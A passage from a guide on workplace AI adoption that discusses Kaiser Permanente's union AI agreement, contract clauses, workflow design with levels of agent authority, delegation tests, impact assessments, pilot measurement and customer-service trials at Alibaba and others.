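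The difference may soon matter. Kaiser Permanente's *KP Proposal to ONFHP and HNHP* (2026), an unsigned draft for unions in Oregon and Hawaii, gives the addendum a first term that ends on 31 December 2026, the day talks on how to rebuild the partnership are due to finish. If the two sides cannot agree on a new term, the addendum lasts as long as the partnership agreement, so the AI terms would not lapse at New Year. But terms found only in the addendum would depend on the partnership surviving, whereas the local contracts in Oregon run until June 2029. OFNHP describes the structure of the deal as identical across the Alliance, so other unions probably face the same problem.

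The task force was due within 120 days of ratification, a deadline that fell between mid-July and mid-August 2026, but it is unclear whether the group has met. In July, Kochan and colleagues still treated its launch as a next step. In late September, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reported that Kaiser was upgrading its project database, though this may only restate the plan. There seems to be no public example yet of a tool that Kaiser changed, delayed or dropped because of the agreement.

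Other Kaiser staff have been less patient. KFF Health News' *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join Strike Over Use Of AI* reports that two unions outside the Alliance called a one-day strike in March 2026 over AI in mental health care, and that Kaiser accused them of misrepresenting its plans. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026), call-centre nurses complain that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings above quality. These nurses were preparing for contract negotiations just after the Alliance finished its own, so they probably belong to another union.

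The agreement covers only about a quarter of Kaiser's staff. Many AI tools will also affect members of the Coalition, the other large group of unions, but the negotiators never decided whether the Coalition should have a seat on the task force.

### Listening without a union at IBM and EXL

Most American employers have no union to negotiate with. IBM and EXL, the two companies that Partnership on AI presents as models, gave workers a say in the weakest ways. IBM interviewed workers, and EXL surveyed about one in twelve of its staff. Asking workers what they want before choosing a tool is good timing, and it is closer to what the Kaiser unions mean by "inception" than to what Kaiser's management means. EXL's survey about its AI rules could also have led to quick changes, since a company can rewrite an unclear rule without anyone's permission.

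The company leaders who gave these accounts can describe what they asked staff and what they did next, but they cannot reliably say whether staff felt free to answer honestly, and they have little reason to list the proposals that management rejected. That information would have to come from employees. The most useful case would be one in which managers wanted a tool that staff did not want. Until a company publishes such a case, outsiders cannot tell whether managers acted on what staff said or already agreed with them.

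Kaiser's agreement has not passed that test yet either. But it is public and sets deadlines, so staff can point out when Kaiser misses one, whereas EXL's employees can only hope for another survey. Kochan and colleagues think non-union employers could copy Kaiser's structures, but they don't say what would make managers act on the advice.

### The clauses that matter

A union's summary can describe much stronger commitments than the contract contains. The Alliance of Health Care Unions' *Highlights of the 2026 Alliance-KP Agreement* (2026) tells members of a joint commitment that AI will "support—not replace" workers, but the agreed text contains no such commitment. Protection against layoffs comes from an older job-security agreement, which the AI text only refers to. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the opening principles set no clear, enforceable guardrails.

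Here are weak and strong versions of seven clauses. The wording on the right is invented for the billing desk. The company and its clerks would have to bargain over the numbers.

| Clause | Weak | Strong enough to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "Timely communication" | 90 days before the company signs a contract or puts a tool to a new use |
| Scope | "AI that monitors staff" | Any software that scores, ranks or schedules staff or takes over their tasks |
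| Data access | "Transparency" | Error rates, test results and a list of the staff data used, within ten days of a request |
| Expert | "May invite experts" | The clerks choose one and the company pays, up to a fixed sum |
| Monitoring | "Ethical use" | No individual rankings, and no discipline based on a score alone |
| Retraining | "Learning opportunities" | 40 paid hours before the change, at present pay |
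| Disputes | "The parties will discuss" | An arbitrator decides within 30 days, and the tool waits |

Most of Kaiser's language on AI is of the weaker kind. Kaiser must inform the union, "per local practice", of any new AI that it will use to monitor productivity or performance. The clause doesn't specify how many days' notice Kaiser must give, so an email the week before would be enough if that is local practice. The clause also covers tools that "will be implemented", which suggests that Kaiser informs the union after deciding to use them. Casino workers got more time in the Culinary Union's 2023 contracts with the large Las Vegas hotels, which provide for up to six months' notice of new technology that could affect jobs.

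A narrow scope can make a strong rule possible. Under the Writers Guild's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios, which ran until May 2026, a studio could not require a writer to use generative AI to write a script, but it could require other software, such as a plagiarism checker. An arbitrator can apply that rule easily because the only question is whether the studio required the writer to use the AI. Kaiser's promise of "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate" is much harder to apply because the two sides will disagree about what is appropriate in the cases that matter.

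Kaiser's unions gained least on access to information. The task force will hear about planned rollouts, but the text gives its members no right to see test results or the list of tools that the unions kept asking for. The screenwriters won a small but useful right to be told if any material a studio gave them came from AI. Each studio also had to meet the guild twice a year, on request, to discuss its current and planned uses of generative AI.

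Kaiser's task force can bring in outside experts, including academics, but the text does not specify who chooses or pays them. If management does both, the unions will hear from experts management favors.

The AI provisions require Kaiser only to notify the unions about monitoring. The Las Vegas contracts give the union a right to bargain over technology that tracks workers' locations or their messages to each other. That right gives hotel housekeepers a way to influence the tracking before it starts, whereas notice mostly helps workers prepare for it.

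Kaiser's strongest promises on retraining are about money and appear in other parts of the deal. Kaiser raised its contribution to a joint training fund from 0.5% to 0.7% of payroll, and UNAC/UHCP's *2025 Kaiser Bargaining National Tentative Agreements* (2026) lists tuition support that rises from $3,000 a year to $5,000 by 2029. Some members of the AI subgroup still thought the existing programmes were too slow for someone whose job changes suddenly. The task force can advise on training for particular tools but does not write the training plans.

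Only the monitoring paragraph has its own dispute process, which uses the local contracts and expressly excludes the national procedure. This could help the unions, because local grievances can reach an arbitrator. But a nurse could win a grievance by showing that Kaiser failed to give notice and still have to work under the monitoring tool.

A union with little bargaining power should probably prioritise early notice and arbitration. Early notice gives members time to organise around the other issues, and without arbitration the union would struggle to enforce the other clauses in a serious disagreement.

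### Speed, confidentiality and scattered decisions

Kaiser's managers argued most often that AI moves fast and consultation is slow. The record only partly supports this. The AI talks finished in three and a half months, but the pay dispute held up the result until spring. This suggests a drawback of putting AI into a general contract, since a wage dispute can delay rules that both sides already accept. An employer and union could avoid this by signing the AI terms separately.

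The unions replied that late consultation causes delay, because staff find the faults after the employer has paid for the tool. Members of the subgroup described tools that Kaiser bought or introduced before workers could comment, and others for which it asked for comments but didn't incorporate them. Managers also accepted that moving too quickly can lead to expensive rework. These are recollections, and nobody counted how many projects ran late or why, so neither side has proved its point about speed.

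Confidentiality is a fair reason not to share a vendor's prices during a negotiation, but it matters little at the earliest stage. Nurses can explain why an advice line is slow without seeing a vendor's quote. For later stages, a few worker members can sign confidentiality agreements, as was done for the screenwriters' meetings with the studios. Kaiser's union leaders already sit on a joint task force that looks for cost savings, so they presumably see some sensitive figures.

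Kaiser's regions and departments buy their own technology, and even some managers in the subgroup did not know who decided what. This made it harder to involve workers, but it is a poor reason to leave them out, because an employer needs a list of its AI tools anyway to check them for safety and bias. The agreement solves only part of the problem, because a tool that one region buys for itself falls outside the task force's normal scope, and staff may most need early warning about such tools.

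Comments during rollout can still improve training or remove an irritating screen, so labour's central claim that late consultation changes nothing is a little too strong. But these comments are much less likely to stop a purchase or turn a scoring tool into something else. Managers were right that early involvement also has limits, because union representatives are busy and different tools need different expertise. Five people on a national task force cannot know every job in a company of this size, so a lot depends on the unit-based teams.

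Both sides also kept some objections to themselves. Several managers told the researchers privately that they saw little value in Kaiser's existing joint committees. Union members suspected that managers just didn't want any more committees. The subgroup might have designed a better task force if someone had raised these doubts openly and asked which of the existing committees had ever changed a decision.

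### Signs that participation is only for show

An employer can run surveys, panels and committees for years without changing a single decision. Workers and governing groups can look for these signs:

- Nobody in the meeting can sign the contract or refuse to. Staff are then talking to people who will pass on a summary.
- Every question is about training and communication. The employer has already decided what to buy and for what purpose.
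- Managers choose the worker members, and keep choosing the ones who like the product.
- The worker members never meet without managers. At Kaiser the unions had a day to themselves before bargaining and held private meetings during it.
- The employer collects comments but never answers them. A short written refusal with a reason is better, because staff can argue with a reason.
- Managers cite empty chairs as proof that nobody is interested, although worker members get no paid time to prepare.
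- The employer counts meetings, attendance or survey responses as results.

None of these proves bad faith. A manager may have good reasons to turn down ten proposals, and a new committee may need months to achieve anything. After a year, the governing group should ask for one decision that changed because workers objected. If the only example is something trivial, such as a friendlier name for the software, the clerks will already have noticed that their objections have little effect.

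## Designing the future workflow

The company now has a map of the billing desk, figures for its time and errors, and the clerks' ideas about how beginners should learn. It has to turn these into a target workflow, and it can't leave the job to engineers. Bandara and colleagues argue that AI tools now write so much of an agent's code that the bottleneck has moved to framing the problem, designing the workflow and understanding the business.

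The design takes five steps:

1. State the purpose.
2. Decide who does each task.
3. Set the AI's authority over each action.
4. Place the human checks.
5. Plan for errors and outages.

### From the purpose to the outage plan

A good purpose names a result and something the employer won't sacrifice to get it. The billing desk wants to answer routine disputes within one day without more reopened cases. Without the condition about reopened cases, an agent that sent quick, wrong replies would count as a success.

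Before buying an AI tool, an employer can decide how staff will use the time it saves. A vendor's productivity figure is a poor substitute for that decision. *A People Challenge, Not a Tech One* (2026) summarises work by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research institute, with eight organisations that were adopting AI. A senior leader at one of them, a bank, complained that a technology company was selling a 20% productivity gain that the bank had no way to measure. The leader also wondered whether software developers would use the time for their own development or to build more features.

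Next, the designers decide whether each task on the map should stay with a person, go to AI, be shared between them or be dropped. In *Successful AI implementation should be as human as humanly possible*, Basyn, chief digital officer of the recruitment company Adecco, says the company asked its recruiters which steps were repetitive and administrative, and built agents for those. The agents now source, score and shortlist candidates. Scoring 250 applications for one job is repetitive, but it also determines who gets an interview. Designers should split such a task to separate the routine handling from the decision. Basyn reports that candidates rate the experience at about 4.5 out of 5, but doesn't mention whether that includes candidates the agents rejected.

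The AI's authority can have four levels:

- Suggest: the AI points something out, and a person does the work with or without the suggestion.
- Draft: the AI produces a complete piece of work, and a person edits, discards or sends it.
- Act with approval: the AI prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees.
- Act alone: the AI acts within set limits, and a person looks at a sample afterwards.

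The employer should set an agent's level of autonomy separately for each action it performs. At a billing desk, an agent could sort emails alone, draft replies, and issue refunds with approval. Approval is often a weak check, because a clerk can click "approve" without opening the account. The agent's access rights should match its limits, so an agent that may not issue refunds shouldn't have a login that allows them.

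The new workflow needs to include time for checking drafts. If a clerk takes three minutes to compare a draft with the account, checking 280 routine drafts a week takes 14 hours. The desk now spends 42 hours a week on these disputes, so it can save 28 at most. A plan to save 39 hours would leave about 40 seconds per draft, which is enough time to read the reply but not to find out whether it is true.

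Basyn argues that nobody can audit every step an agent takes, which is true of an agent that takes thousands. Basyn proposes that companies audit the agent's "intent, constraints, ethics and values" instead, but that audit won't show whether the company owes a customer $30. It makes more sense to check every step that reaches a customer or moves money, and sample the others.

The last step is to plan for failures. An agent tends to repeat its mistakes, so the plan should name who corrects the case, who tells the customer, and who looks for other customers with the same wrong reply. The desk also needs staff as well as templates to handle outages. It gets about 56 routine disputes a day, which take 8.4 hours by hand and 2.8 with the agent. Each day of outage therefore adds 5.6 hours of work, and customers will have to wait if the company has cut the team to match the 2.8 hours.

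### Three tests for handing over a task

The CIVIC-AI white paper by Wu and colleagues offers three tests for deciding how much to delegate. Verifiability is whether a qualified person can inspect the output and notice a failure. Reversibility is whether someone can correct an error before it does serious harm. Stakes are the consequences if the decision is wrong, late or hard to contest. Dayos asked much the same questions about its IT requests, so the tests are hardly new, but the point about contesting a decision matters for workers.

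Here are the tests applied to four tasks from earlier examples:

| Task | Can a qualified person check it? | Can someone undo a mistake? | What is at stake? | Sensible authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort billing emails by topic | Yes, at a glance | Yes, by moving the email | Usually a short delay | Act alone, with a weekly sample |
| Refund $30 for a double charge | Yes, against the account | Partly, since customers resent repaying | Little per case, more if the agent repeats the error | Act with approval, under a daily limit |
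| Write up a social worker's visit | Only someone who was there, and only while they remember it | Yes, until a colleague acts on the note | Someone's care or safety | Draft |
| Score a call agent's empathy from a transcript | Hardly, because experienced listeners may disagree | A manager can withdraw a warning but not the strain | Pay and job | Suggest calls for a team leader to hear |

Wu and colleagues don't provide a rule for combining the answers. A cautious employer would set the level based on the worst answer and raise it only if evidence supports doing so.

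In the email example, the company wants bereavement cases to go straight to a person, but the sorting agent decides which emails count as bereavements. If it files one under "late payment", a grieving customer may get a cheerful templated reply. The stakes of a task depend on what happens next, and they can vary from one email to another. The company could send every email that mentions a death or a lawyer to a clerk, and accept that many will be false alarms.

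The tests also depend on who does the checking. A beginner may be unable to verify a draft that an experienced clerk can verify in three minutes.

Some tasks should stay with people even when an agent does them well. Wu and colleagues want people to keep more authority over tasks that involve setting goals, interpreting ambiguous evidence, establishing whether a result is valid or determining how others will use it. At the billing desk, people would set the rules on who gets a refund, while an agent could do the arithmetic.

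### Six conditions for augmentation

A workflow can pass the three tests task by task and still leave people with worse jobs. Wu and colleagues therefore define genuine augmentation by six conditions for the whole workflow:

| Condition | Standard | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Durable net value | People and AI together produce a gain that survives a full count of quality, checking, exceptions, repair and mental strain | The apparent gain is work that has moved elsewhere |
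| Meaningful human control | People can detect errors, challenge assumptions, keep the agent within its limits, override it and carry on without it | Approval becomes a ceremony and skills fade |
| Clear accountability and recovery | Named people hold the decision rights, can trace outputs, and know how to escalate problems and what to fall back on | Errors have no owner, and rare cases or outages disrupt the work |
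| Deepening learning | Workers can still build expertise, AI literacy, judgement and responsibility | Workers lose the tasks they learned from and come to depend on the AI |
| Career pathways | Entry-level jobs and routes to promotion survive or grow | Junior roles disappear and people can't move up |
| Job purpose | Workers gain motivation, agency and a sense of meaning | AI gets the tasks people like, and people get the rest |

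An employer can assess value, control and accountability during design, at launch and in regular reviews. It needs to observe learning, careers and purpose repeatedly over a longer period.

This is why a design can look fine at launch and fail years later. Suppose the billing desk has twelve clerks who have each written thousands of replies by hand and quickly notice when a draft gets the rules on late payments wrong. If 15% of them leave each year and are replaced, about five of the twelve will be new within three years, and none of them will have handled routine disputes without a draft in front of them. A clerk will still read every draft, as the rule requires, and the log will record it, but some of the clerks may not recognise a bad draft.

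Human control then fails because people haven't learned the judgement it requires, even though the procedure hasn't changed. Wu and colleagues conclude that control requires learning and career paths, which are also a matter of fairness to junior staff. This is plausible, but they base it on reasoning about how people acquire judgement and don't measure it in any workplace.

Careers and a sense of purpose can also decline without anyone noticing. Once beginners have nothing to practise on, the company may hire only experienced clerks, but the supply will shrink if other employers stop training beginners too. The remaining clerks deal with bereavements and legal threats all day. Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) describes this effect in call centres, where automating simple, emotionally neutral requests leaves staff with a higher share of difficult ones.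 Although some people enjoy the challenge, others burn out.

The six conditions come from one day of discussion at a workshop whose participants came from universities, companies and government. Three of the paper's contributors work at Singapore's Ministry of Manpower. Wu and colleagues don't report testing whether workflows that meet all six conditions turn out better than others, and they leave thresholds to each sector. When they applied the conditions to Singapore's own labour statistics, they found preliminary evidence of net value but too little evidence to judge learning, careers or purpose. Employers will probably also find those three hard to judge.

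The six conditions are also demanding. A company that automates a dull task and hires one fewer beginner would fail the condition on career pathways, even if the remaining employees were happier. The conditions are therefore more useful as questions to consider than as a pass-or-fail test.

Workers with formal authority over an agent may still lack the ability to control it. Among young workers in Singapore, 38% of those with secondary qualifications used new technology at work, compared with 74% of degree holders. A rule that anyone may override the agent will therefore help some workers more than others. Wu and colleagues want employers to assess what people can actually do.

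### A survey with an AI interviewer

The white paper works through one case in detail, a social survey in which an AI system interviews people. A labour ministry might use such a survey to find out how AI has affected people's jobs.

At the design stage, the researchers define the purpose, the concepts they want to measure, the opening questions and the final questionnaire. The agent has authority to suggest. It reviews the wording and flags questions that are ambiguous or might measure the wrong thing.

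The agent has more freedom during data collection. It conducts the interviews, rephrases questions and asks follow-ups within limits the researchers have approved. The researchers monitor sensitive conversations and review the sequence of questions it asked. If the agent rephrases the approved question "How has AI affected your job?" as "How has AI made your job easier?", it will get more positive answers. Because the agent's wording affects the answers, the researchers need to keep a record of what it asked each person.

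This stage meets the paper's tests least well. Researchers can discard a bad interview, but they can't ask the same person the original question as if for the first time. They also can't read every path in a survey of 10,000 people. If they read the first hundred interviews closely, they would at least catch systematic rewording before it ruins the rest.

Once the answers are in, the agent sorts them into categories and flags outliers and conflicts. The researchers inspect its errors, settle disagreements and approve the final coding. Wu and colleagues also want researchers to do the initial coding themselves, because people who see the AI's answer first tend to stay close to it, and because junior researchers learn judgement this way. That seems to conflict with having the agent sort the answers first, but junior researchers could devise the categories and code a few hundred answers by hand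 before they see the agent's version. The agent can then code the rest.

In the final stage, the agent helps with synthesis and exploratory analysis. The researchers choose the weighting (how much each group's answers count towards the total), interpret the findings and authorise any important use of them. An error here could mislead a minister, and the researchers' authorisation offers little protection if they can't tell how the agent produced the evidence.

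Wu and colleagues suggest comparing the AI interviewer with a human interviewer and a fixed questionnaire, but they report no results. Their example therefore shows how to divide the work, but not whether this division produces a better survey. They draw a general rule from the example that agents should do work where the gains grow with scale, people can reverse the agents' actions, and errors stay visible.

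### Assessing the effects on workers

Before the pilot, someone should assess how the draft design would affect the people doing the work. Employers can choose from several published methods for this, but there is little evidence so far that any of them changes decisions.

The most thorough assessment for workplaces is IFOW's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, published in 2023 with a grant from the UK's data protection regulator. Managers with formal responsibility for the system complete it together with workforce representatives. The managers first record the main design choices and the risks in context, then set out who may be affected and how they will choose whom to consult (IFOW, 2023). Together with those people, they review the design, write stories of how different users would experience it, and list the risks. The resulting mitigation plan can change the design or give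 workers new entitlements and rewards. At the billing desk, the plan might include a lower daily target, protected training time or higher pay for harder cases. The evaluation continues after launch, and IFOW recommends a standing forum of managers and workers where staff can challenge the system.

The method is aimed mainly at systems that make or inform decisions about hiring, pay, performance or discipline, so it suits call-scoring software better than an agent that drafts emails. An early step lets the employer decide whether a full assessment would be proportionate, and a busy manager could use that step to skip the rest. The process also requires a technical audit, but IFOW acknowledges that it gives no specifications for choosing a good auditor. *GWAIA* (Gilbert, Thomas and Brewin, 2024) adapts the process for union representatives, who can use it in collective bargaining. There seems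 to be little published evidence of the method's use. An undated entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, includes an invitation to get in touch about pilots, which suggests that the method still needed employers to try it.

Partnership on AI offers a checklist of 10 signs that a system may help workers and 18 signs that it may harm them. The employer fills it in with the affected workers and gives the most weight to the workers with the least power. The employer must answer every item and mark a sign as present unless it judges the likelihood to be zero. It then records who gains and who loses, and repeats the exercise for suppliers, customers and competitors.

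The billing agent would trigger several warnings. Partnership on AI flags systems that eliminate more than 10% of a job's tasks, weighted by their importance to the final output. Routine disputes take 35% of the desk's hours, so they probably exceed that threshold even if each one matters less than a bereavement case. The agent would also make the remaining work harder on average and give beginners fewer chances to learn. If it logs how long each clerk spends on a draft, it would also add detailed monitoring.

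The guidelines don't allow the employer to offset harms with benefits. Faster replies for customers can't make up for the loss of beginners' tasks, because different people gain and lose. The employer needs a plan for each risk, starting with the most severe, and can remove the risk, reduce it or compensate the people affected. If none of these options works, Partnership on AI considers this a strong argument for changing the system or its use.

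This is a good rule, but the threshold for marking a risk may be too low. Hardly any risk has zero likelihood, so a conscientious team could tick all 18, and a careless team could then dismiss the list as alarmist. Ranking the risks by severity would help. Partnership on AI published the guidelines as a first version, based partly on ideas that nobody had yet applied in practice, and was still looking for examples of use at the time.

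Large companies may prefer ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), an international standard for organisations that develop or use AI. It gives guidance on timing, thresholds for sensitive uses, approval, later reviews and measures against harm, and includes a sample template. Each organisation allocates the responsibilities itself. The standard fits well with ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that some companies already follow. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42005 mentions "unwanted reductions in workforce" as a concern, but workers are only one of many groups that an assessment might cover, so the company should name the clerks as an affected group and ask them to help fill in the template. There seems to be no published case of an employer redesigning jobs because of the standard.

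Better evidence on what such assessments achieve comes from outside the workplace. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports on three pilots, with the city of San José, a South African service for survivors of gender-based violence, and a wellness company in San Francisco. Participants didn't need technical knowledge to identify risks that a technical audit would miss. For example, they saw that a city system could lead to homeless people being criminalised. But the findings had influence when there was outside pressure, from the press or a legal mandate, for example. Data & Society warns that assessments risk becoming symbolic without a commitment to act.

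The CIPD, Britain's professional body for HR, describes a case at a small public company it calls InnovationCo. The company was introducing AI for maintenance planning in a safety-critical, unionised sector. The project began as a technical safety exercise, so the team had no formal way to report effects on people's jobs. A national HR lead had recommended talking to the unions early, but HR had no part in the pilot. The technology provider began to steer the project instead.

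IFOW then ran interviews and a workshop in which engineers, managers and the provider mapped how information flowed and discussed how the tool could develop engineers' skills. Afterwards, senior managers agreed to require a formal change process, and the organisation paused its innovation processes to look at the combined effects of its pilots. The group also proposed a new panel on work design and considered involving the unions earlier. The pause is a real result, but the panel and the union involvement were still plans. The account comes from organisations that promote this kind of work, and it doesn't report whether any engineer's job improved.

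For the billing desk, it is probably enough to spend an afternoon going through the Partnership on AI list with four or five clerks. The call-scoring software should go through the full IFOW process. In either case, the governing group should require the finished assessment before it releases money for the pilot, because this requirement is the closest thing to outside pressure within a company. A works council can add more pressure by making its consent depend on the mitigation plan.

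### Beginners' tasks or the full saving

The company still has to respond to the clerks' suggestion about beginners. If the agent drafts all 280 routine replies, the desk saves 28 hours a week. If beginners handle a third of the disputes by themselves, it saves about 19. If they write their own reply to that third and then compare it with the agent's, it saves 14, but they get immediate feedback. The actual savings under both beginner options would be smaller, because beginners work slowly and someone has to check their work.

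The case for taking the full saving is stronger than its critics tend to admit. Customers get faster answers, and clerks can spend the time saved on the 120 difficult disputes. If the agent becomes far more accurate than any clerk, learning to write routine replies may be of little use. It is also unclear how much clerks learn about hard disputes by handling easy ones. Some training can happen elsewhere, for instance on closed cases with known outcomes.

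But the company's design relies on clerks to catch the agent's mistakes and to work without it during an outage. As long as it does, the company needs people who can do the work, and nine hours a week is a fairly modest amount of time to spend training them. Keeping a third of the disputes for beginners seems the sensible starting point. Those disputes should be chosen to teach the main rules and a few of the traps, since a random third would mostly be the same kind of double charge. If a reliable automatic check later replaces the clerks' review, the company can reduce the share.

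The head of customer service shouldn't decide alone how much work to keep for beginners. Cutting that share saves money in this year's budget, but the resulting shortage of skilled clerks may not appear until someone else has the job. The governing group should set the share and require its own approval for any cut, especially in the week the bills go out.

### Designs that go out of date

Engineers reasonably object that a carefully planned workflow may soon be obsolete. Bandara and colleagues describe AI tools as a moving target and note that organisations fear committing to long-term designs for this reason. A division of tasks that takes four months to negotiate could be based on the weaknesses of a model that the vendor has already replaced.

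Organisations should treat the target workflow as a version that they will revise by a set date. Some parts should change slowly, such as the purpose, who answers for mistakes, which decisions people keep and how beginners learn. The AI agent's authority over each action can change more often. CIPD similarly advises revisiting job design as a tool evolves.

The billing desk could review the design every six months. A model update or a new use for the agent's logs should already trigger a review by the governing group. The company should also bring the review forward if:

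- the error rate in the weekly sample rises above the 6% that clerks get wrong now
- clerks stop editing drafts, because the drafts have become very good or nobody is reading them
- a third of the clerks have joined since the launch
- the clerks' representatives ask for a review.

A review can lower the agent's authority as well as raise it. If reviews could only raise it, the workflow could gradually shift from helping people do the work to automating it, as can happen with customer-service chatbots.

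Raising it requires more evidence than most people expect. Suppose two clerks check a random sample of 200 drafts and find no serious error. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or about four serious errors a week among 280 replies. The company might accept that rate for double charges but not for threats to cut off someone's electricity.

Frequent redesign also causes problems. Clerks can't become good at a workflow that changes every month, and in Germany a change in what the software records may need the works council's consent again. When a better model comes out, the company should therefore review the workflow before changing it. It should schedule the first review before the vendor's contract renews, while it can still negotiate or leave.

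## Piloting new methods and counting their full cost

The plan for the billing desk assumes that a clerk can check a draft in three minutes and that drafts will seldom need much correction. Nobody knows yet whether either is true. A pilot, a limited trial on real work, lets the company find out while it can still change the design or drop it. In France, the company must finish consulting staff before the pilot starts.

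### Finding a fair comparison

Measuring the work before and after a tool arrives can give a badly wrong estimate of the tool's effect. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested an AI assistant that suggested to customer-service staff what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that the average chat fell from 534 seconds to 508 among staff who received the assistant. Compared with staff who didn't have it, they saved only about 6 seconds. Most of the fall would therefore have happened anyway, and a before-and-after comparison would have made the assistant's effect look more than four times as large as it was.

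A company can create a comparison group by person, by case or by start date. Alibaba did it by person, giving the assistant to a random half of nearly 6,000 staff. This would work poorly for a billing desk with twelve clerks, because one unusually fast clerk could decide the result. The desk's email system could instead send a random half of the routine disputes to the AI agent. Each clerk would then work both with and without the agent, so differences between clerks would largely cancel out. However, clerks may start copying the agent's phrases into replies they write themselves, which would make the two methods look more alike than they are.

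A staggered rollout suits an employer with many teams, because everyone gets the tool eventually and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The employer should choose the order at random, since managers may otherwise send their best people first. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a staggered rollout in which managers chose when each person got the tool. Staff with the tool resolved 2.5 chats an hour and those who never got it resolved 1.7, an apparent advantage of 47%. But the first group had already resolved 2.0 an hour before getting it. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for individual differences, experience and the time of year, the gain was 15%.

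### What to measure, and for how long

Before anyone sees a result, the governing group should choose one main outcome and a few others that must not get worse, and write down how it will calculate each. Otherwise someone will pick whichever figure improved. If a company tests a useless tool on ten unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change.

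The measures of workload, discretion and learning used in the baseline should appear in the same report as speed and errors. The billing desk should add a monthly test in which beginners resolve a few disputes without the agent. If HR collects these figures separately and delivers them a month later, the decision to expand will already have been made on the basis of speed.

Speed is also easy to overweight because it takes so little data to measure. A difference of two minutes per case might show up within a week or two. Errors are rarer, so a change in accuracy takes longer to detect. Suppose the clerks get 6% of disputes wrong now and would get 4% wrong with the agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the company would need to score about 1,860 cases under each method. With half of the desk's routine disputes, or 140 a week, going to each method, this would take 13 weeks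 even if someone scored every reply.

Three months is therefore a reasonable minimum for a pilot at this desk, and the pilot should include several of the weeks when bills go out. Three months is too short to show whether beginners become good clerks, so measurement of their progress has to continue after the main decision.

### An apparent saving of 53%

Suppose another team handles 1,000 cases a week at 30 minutes each. With AI, handling takes 14 minutes, and the vendor's presentation promises a saving of 53%. The full count looks like this:

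| Work | Calculation | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Present method | 1,000 cases at 30 minutes | 500 |
| Handling with AI | 1,000 cases at 14 minutes | 233 |
| Checking | 1,000 cases at 7 minutes | 117 |
| Rework | 60 cases at 50 minutes | 50 |
| Exceptions | Cases the AI can't handle | 30 |
| Training | Courses, practice and questions to colleagues | 20 |
| Total with AI | | 450 |

The team saves 50 hours, or 10%. Three more minutes of checking per case would add 50 hours and erase that saving, as would twice as much rework.

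A manager can make a pilot's results look better by having staff spend less time on checks. Cutting each check from seven minutes to four doubles the saving to 20%, at least until missed errors lead to rework or complaints. The pilot should therefore record how long checks take and how many errors they catch, and managers should not change the checking time until they have the error figures.

The result also depends on whose hours the team counts. If another department does the rework and senior staff elsewhere handle the exceptions, the team uses only 370 hours. Its manager can honestly report a saving of 26%, because the other 80 hours are charged to other budgets.

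The count also has to include rework under the present method. If the 30-minute average leaves it out, the comparison understates the saving from AI. Reworking 40 cases a week at 50 minutes each would raise the present total to 533 hours and the saving to about 16%. Some training is needed only once, so the saving could rise after the first few months, though new staff and model updates will require more training.

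The licence fee is an additional cost. At $40 an hour, 50 hours of staff time a week are worth $2,000, so a contract that costs more than that per week loses money unless customers also get faster or better service.

A better model will improve these figures, but by less than its demonstration suggests. If AI cut the handling time to zero and nothing else changed, the team would still need 217 hours for the other work, so a 100% saving in handling time would be a 57% saving overall. To save much more, the employer would need evidence about errors showing that it can safely check less.

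### Customer service: beginners gain most

The staggered rollout that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied took place mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21 at an American company that sells business software. The data cover 5,172 customer-support staff, most of them in the Philippines. The tool was built on GPT-3, a model from 2020, and suggested replies that staff could edit or ignore.

The least skilled and least experienced staff gained most, resolving about 30% more problems an hour. Staff with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. The company had first run a randomised trial with about 50 people, but the researchers had no data on its control group. An employer that runs a randomised trial should keep the control group's results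 too.

AI may not stop beginners from learning. When the software failed, staff who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely, so they had apparently learned something. This is encouraging for the billing desk, but the clerks there may learn less because they will receive a finished reply, while those staff still held the conversation themselves.

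Alibaba's randomised trial is larger and newer, though its data are from early 2024. It covered 5,940 staff with less than a year in the job, and 2.56 million chats over four weeks. Staff with access to the assistant identified the customer's problem 8% faster and got slightly better ratings, up 0.04 on a five-point scale. They used its suggestions in about a fifth of their chats, so the effect of using it was larger than these averages.

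However, customers came back with the same problem just as often, in about 38% of cases. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what staff could offer customers hadn't changed. If a customer wants $80 back and the clerk can refund only $50, AI can help the clerk explain the limit faster and more politely, but the customer will still call again about the other $30.

The average also hid opposite effects: ratings rose by 0.81 points among the fifth of staff with the lowest initial ratings, but fell by 0.28 points among the top fifth, whose customers also came back slightly more often. The top performers used the assistant least, so blind trust in it probably doesn't explain their worse results. Ni and colleagues think it disrupted how they handled several chats at once, since they spent longer away from each customer. The evidence is only suggestive, but it is a good reason not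 to make a tool compulsory for everyone just because the average improved.

Neither experiment can be used to predict what a current model would save, because today's models write better suggestions and can handle many of these chats alone. The pattern of who gains may last longer than the 15% figure, since it appeared with two different tools several years apart. Quicker chats will probably still leave some problems unsolved, because solving them depends on the company's rules as much as on the model.

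### Office work: less email, as many meetings

Microsoft ran the largest randomised trial of general office work with its Copilot assistant, built into Outlook, Teams and Word. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months, between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them received the tool.

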